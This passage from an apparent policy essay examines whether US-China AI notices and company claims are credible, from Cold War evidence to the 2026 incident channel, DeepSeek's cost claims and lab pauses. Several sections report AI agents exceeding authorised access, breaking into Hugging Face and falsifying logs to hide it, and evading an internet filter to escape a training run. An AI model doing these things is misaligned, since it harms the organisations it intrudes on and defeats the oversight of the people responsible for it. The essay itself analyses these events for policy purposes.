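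China's warning was true, and the United States could not check the intention it described, so the case resembles a rival rejecting an honest AI notice. But US officials also distrusted the Indian ambassador who passed the warning on, and some thought China was too weak to fight, so we can't tell from this case alone how much each reason mattered.

Sartori tests the theory statistically on many disputes. In the theory, a rival catches a state bluffing if the state makes a threat, the rival persists, and the state then gives way. Sartori mainly tests whether a dispute is more likely to escalate when the defending state has a record of being caught bluffing. Sartori also tests whether a bad record makes other states more willing to start disputes with that state, whether it affects the state's own decision to attempt deterrence, and how the military balance matters. Sartori concludes that a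 reputation for honesty makes diplomacy more effective. Tingley and Walter (2011) summarise this as better negotiating with foreign leaders, and also cite Michael Tomz's finding that governments with good records obtained better loans.

Tingley and Walter contrast these results with the work of Mercer and others who found that past conduct mattered little. Reputation is also hard to measure. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study of reputation for resolve because it measures whether a country won or lost its last dispute, not what anyone then thought of the country. Sartori's test has a similar problem. A state that gives way may have been bluffing, or may have meant the threat and changed its mind, and the historical data show only that it gave way. Countries that often back down may also be weak or poorly led, and rivals might press them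 for that reason without considering their honesty.

A rival can test a threat by defying it, and a lender soon notices when a government misses a payment. A rival that doubts a denial of a fine-tuning run has no similar way to test it. Sartori's evidence therefore supports the view that exposed bluffs damage credibility, but it has little bearing on statements that nobody can test.

### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

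The other broad study examines what officials believed at the time. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) collected more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. The documents contain public and private Soviet statements and the White House's assessments of how determined Moscow was.

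Katagiri and Min digitised the documents and turned them into data using statistical learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples. They then compared how strongly the White House's assessments responded to words and to material actions such as troop movements. Actions influenced the assessments more than statements did, and private statements influenced them more than public ones, which were noisier.

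That order contradicts the simplest form of audience-cost theory, in which public statements should be more convincing than private ones. Katagiri and Min explain the result by the amount of information that reaches policymakers, who have to pick out real signals from the noise. A private message carries less risk for the sender but is more precise. A public speech about Berlin also had to suit Soviet citizens, East Germans and other allies, so the White House had more trouble telling which parts were meant for Washington.

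For AI notices, this favours a confidential channel with few, specific messages, which would also reduce the workload problem described earlier. It suggests, too, that a confidential notice will be less convincing than any visible step. A government can back up a notice of a large training run with a visible step, such as showing visitors the site. For an algorithmic advance, it usually has nothing comparable to show except the method itself.

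The finding is limited evidence about reassurance. It comes from one crisis and one receiving government. The White House was judging whether Moscow was willing to fight, and might apply different standards to a claim of restraint. The study measures how much each kind of signal changed officials' beliefs, and does not show that the most persuasive signals were the most truthful. Private messages may also have arrived when the White House was already reconsidering its view.

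### What the historical record leaves out

Historians can study a false declaration only after somebody has exposed it. If a government sent false returns about its biological activities in the 1980s and nobody defected, those returns now look honest. Because the record includes only the liars who were caught, the penalties for lying seem more certain than they are.

A clean record also proves less when lies are rarely exposed. Suppose a government has denied 20 secret projects and nobody has caught it lying. If every denial had been false and each had an independent 5% chance of exposure, the record would still be clean 36% of the time. A rival that initially thought the government equally likely to be always honest or always lying should therefore raise its estimate of honesty only from 50% to 74%. If the alternative is a government that told the truth 19 times and lied once, on the occasion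 that mattered, the estimate should rise only to 51%.

Archives are incomplete in other ways. Russia has kept most of the relevant military records closed. The National Security Archive (2025) reported, citing the *Washington Post*, that the US State Department had deleted previously published documents about the 1983 NATO exercise from its official history of American foreign relations.

Other changes also make it hard to say how any declaration affected trust. By September 1991 the Soviet Union had withdrawn from Afghanistan, allowed Germany to reunite and accepted American inspectors under a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, so Bush had reason to expect cooperation before Gorbachev replied. Relations worsened in the 2000s for reasons that had little to do with short-range weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which reviews American findings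 from 1984 to 2020, reports that Moscow's compliance improved when relations were cooperative and deteriorated when they became adversarial. The US government wrote those findings and may have judged Russian conduct more harshly when relations were bad. But if the pattern is real, unverified promises held up best when the two sides least needed reassurance.

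## AI notices and claims so far, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have been trying to talk about AI since November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without announcing any result. The two countries made their first firm statement that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

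Neither side can check this pledge, because satellites cannot see the software in a command bunker. It also required little of either government. The United States had already published a policy of human control in 2022, few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, and neither government announced any change to its forces as a result. A restrained government and an exploitative one would both have agreed to the pledge, so it should barely have changed either side's view of the other. Its value is probably domestic, since officials in either country can quote it against anyone who proposes an automatic launch system.

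### The incident channel of September 2026

After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the talks would be about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor.

Bessent made a more specific proposal on 20 September, at talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent called it very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The US kept chip export controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to discuss, out of the talks. China's state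 news agency Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

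A week later, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The two governments had apparently agreed to have a line but not yet on what to send over it.

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

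A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a notice, or what a government should do after receiving one. China's public summary also left out the specific work Bessent expected. By early December, neither government had published any of these details or any duty to report algorithmic advances or fine-tuning runs. Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" would not obviously include a laboratory's discovery of a cheaper way to train a model.

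### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

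The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Volný notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. No written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

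The two governments' descriptions of their three meetings in 2026 differ in similar ways:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping models away from non-state actors | A formal dialogue on improving the governance of AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
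| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in any military decision that uses AI | AI always under human control |

Only the incident channel appears in both columns in much the same form. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments' summaries included the commitment on nuclear weapons. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two sides' accounts of the whole May summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity can help two leaders claim success, but it makes a broken promise hard to identify. If China later let an AI system choose targets in a battle, it could truthfully say that it had never publicly promised not to.

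The American version is vague too. Volný asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if limits aren't defined. An officer who approves a machine's plan within seconds is still "involved". An exploitative government could therefore keep most of the speed advantage without breaking the pledge, and one that did break it would be hard to catch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

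The pledge may also last only while both leaders are in power. Trump told Xi that they would avoid trouble during that time, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which notes that Trump has two years left in office.

Actions around the meeting suggested the opposite. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. When Bessent described the pledge on CNBC, he also said that the United States "must stay ahead". White House officials had trusted actions more than words in the Berlin crisis, and Chinese analysts who did the same would find little in these weeks to reassure them.

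Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) describes a dispute in the run-up over rare earth supplies and an American warning to companies about new Chinese regulations.

### Incidents the other side can see

The purpose of a notice about an AI incident depends on whether the incident damaged another country's systems, leaving evidence there, or stayed inside a laboratory and left none in that country.

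A notice from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is an example of the first kind. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes. The notice came late, but the Australian government could still check it against its own server records, as a radar crew can check a launch notice against its screens. Server records are less reliable than radar, however. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

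The victim of such an intrusion usually knows that something happened and wants to know who did it and why. "It was our model, and it was an accident" answers both questions, but only the first answer is at all easy to check. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the timing of the notice matters a lot.

Suppose a government finds an intruder in its networks and thinks accident and attack equally likely. Suppose also that the other side would report 60% of accidents before the government traced them, but only 5% of deliberate attacks, since reporting an attack spoils it. A notice that arrives before the government traces the intrusion raises its estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 92%. If none arrives by then, the estimate falls to 30%. A later claim of accident doesn't change the estimate, because the other side would make that claim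 either way.

A late notice can have an innocent cause. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If companies were so slow that only 20% of accidents led to a prompt notice, silence would lower the estimate only to 46%. A rival would then learn little from silence, and a deliberate attacker could pass off its own silence as the industry's usual slowness. A government could also promptly report one small intrusion to draw attention away from a larger one.

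Bessent told Axios that a Chinese model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and that this had helped convince Beijing of how powerful the technology is. If he is right, information from a rival changed a government's mind about AI. But this is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, and here too the receiving side could presumably check for itself, by looking for traces of the transfer on Chinese networks.

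Outsiders can check almost nothing about an event inside a laboratory. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The chatbot's operator may have had a record of the questions, but could hardly have known that they came from an escaping agent. If the agent had instead found a way to train models at half the cost, there would have been no outside record.

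### What analysts expect of the channel

The analysts who support the channel are mostly thinking of visible incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought leaders should talk quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems. Only Sisson's research accidents could include events a rival cannot see.

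Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules obliging their large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to do it. The American government is some way from having such rules, since Bessent said in October that its reviews of models were voluntary. Until it has them, an American notice about a laboratory will often be a company's statement that an official has passed on without checking. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival would learn a lot about an agent's abilities and the laboratory's defences from a full account of how the agent escaped.

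Others value the habit of contact more than any single notice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need to get used to talking before an emergency forces them to. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each side sees the risks. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche was more worried that the two governments share no criteria for when to send a notice or how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

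Sceptics think the agreement may be little more than a symbol. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought dialogue could help each side understand the risks. Chan warned that distrust could hold back even exchanges of harmless technical information. Semafor found a third group who think talks with China could backfire, and reported that the disagreement does not follow party lines.

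Supporters and sceptics disagree less than they seem to. The supporters have a good case for a line to report accidents that the other side can partly confirm, and the sceptics are right that nothing published so far would make Beijing or Washington more confident about the other's secret research. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and binding duties to report would probably face the same objection.

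### DeepSeek's training bill

Companies have made far more detailed claims than governments. The most closely examined came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which published its V3 model in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

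DeepSeek said its $5.6 million cost figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many readers took it as the cost of catching up with American companies, which DeepSeek had not claimed.

Outsiders could test part of the claim, because DeepSeek also published the model's weights and described its methods. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, or token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

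6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of its chip-hours to this main stage, which means that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million chip-hours for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which is also about 340 trillion a second per chip. The H800 and the H100 do arithmetic at similar speeds, so the speed implied by DeepSeek's claim is not unusual. Most of the saving came from using a small part of the model at a time, and anyone with the model's files can see that it works this way.

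A weakness of the check is that it relies on DeepSeek's own token count, which the weights do not reveal. A company that had trained on twice as much text, or discarded five failed runs, could have published the same files and reported the same cost. The weights also do not show which chips were used. Publishing a method can therefore prove that it works while leaving rivals almost as uncertain as before about the sender's resources.

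DeepSeek wrote for researchers and potential users, and had several reasons to report a low cost. A low figure attracts customers and engineers. It also suggests that American export controls have failed, which might encourage Washington to drop them. A company that had used smuggled chips would also want to name chips it could have bought legally.

Markets reacted about a month later, after DeepSeek released a second model, R1. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had evaded American export controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for stricter controls in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that DeepSeek's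 total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

American companies did not slow down or spend less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would bring forward some releases and that computing power mattered more than ever. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. Both companies were probably preparing these plans before the panic, so DeepSeek's claim may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not prevent it.

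DeepSeek's message contained one alarming claim, that China can build very good models, and one that might have calmed a rival, that it has few chips. American officials believed the first and doubted the second, as a suspicious receiver should when the sender might want to look weak. This left Washington more worried than if it had believed both claims or neither.

### Companies that measure themselves

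In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claim about how much of its own research AI systems now do, which would matter a great deal to a rival government. On 6 September OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

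Anthropic followed on 17 September with an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads" while humans supervise. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

Rater bias is a serious worry, but the trend limits how much a constant bias could explain. If the models wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that humans had led, the true share in August would be about 22%. The same error would have put the February index at about 5%, but it was under 1%. So the error rate either is tiny or has grown since February, perhaps because Claude's contributions now look more like leadership without being so. An outsider can't rule out a growing error rate without seeing the work. Still, a series measured the same way each time gives a rival more evidence than a single announcement.

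The audience for both claims included investors, regulators and possible recruits. An exaggerated figure would help with investors and recruits, and might also support Anthropic's argument that governments and companies should control the pace of AI development. An understated figure would help a company that wanted to avoid regulation. A reader in Beijing who suspected a lie would therefore not know whether the true figure was higher or lower.

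Neither claim produced a visible change of course abroad. The two governments had been preparing their dialogue since May, and Chinese officials did not link anything they did in September to either figure. The figures may have had effects inside ministries or laboratories that will take years to come out, but these are at least as likely to involve acceleration as restraint. The two companies announced faster progress in the same month that Bessent offered Beijing more openness. Unlike Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, they would presumably have made such claims whatever Washington was planning.

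### Pauses that nobody outside could watch

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that they had stopped some activities, which is closer to the reassurance a rival would want. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 31 August Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

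OpenAI's next announcement went further. After the agent's escape on 20 September, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Newspapers reported this as a halt to training its latest models. The sentence can also be read as covering only work in which a model uses tools such as a browser, which would leave other training unaffected. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A foreign analyst would have struggled to tell from public statements what had stopped and why.

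Satellite images would not have shown a pause either. The most visible sign was a missing product. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue by doing so, as Anthropic had when it delayed the first Claude. But a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it in its own research, which is the use a rival government would fear most.

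The announcements were aimed mainly at the American public and officials, who had just learned that AI agents had attacked a company. A false announcement would have let OpenAI keep its lead while the public and officials relaxed. But it would have been risky, because many employees would have known it was false, and false public statements can bring lawsuits and investigations. A pause at a large company is therefore easier to believe than a denial from a secret project with a few dozen staff. The most likely deception would be to define the pause narrowly, because nobody could be prosecuted for that.

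None of this persuaded competitors to stop. Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September, five days after news of OpenAI's broadest pause. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. No Chinese developer is known to have paused in response. Asked in early October about executives who feared losing control of their models, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down." By 20 November he was telling CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

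On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised in response that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see whether a pause was real and how broad it was. The Chinese government would still have to decide whether to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.
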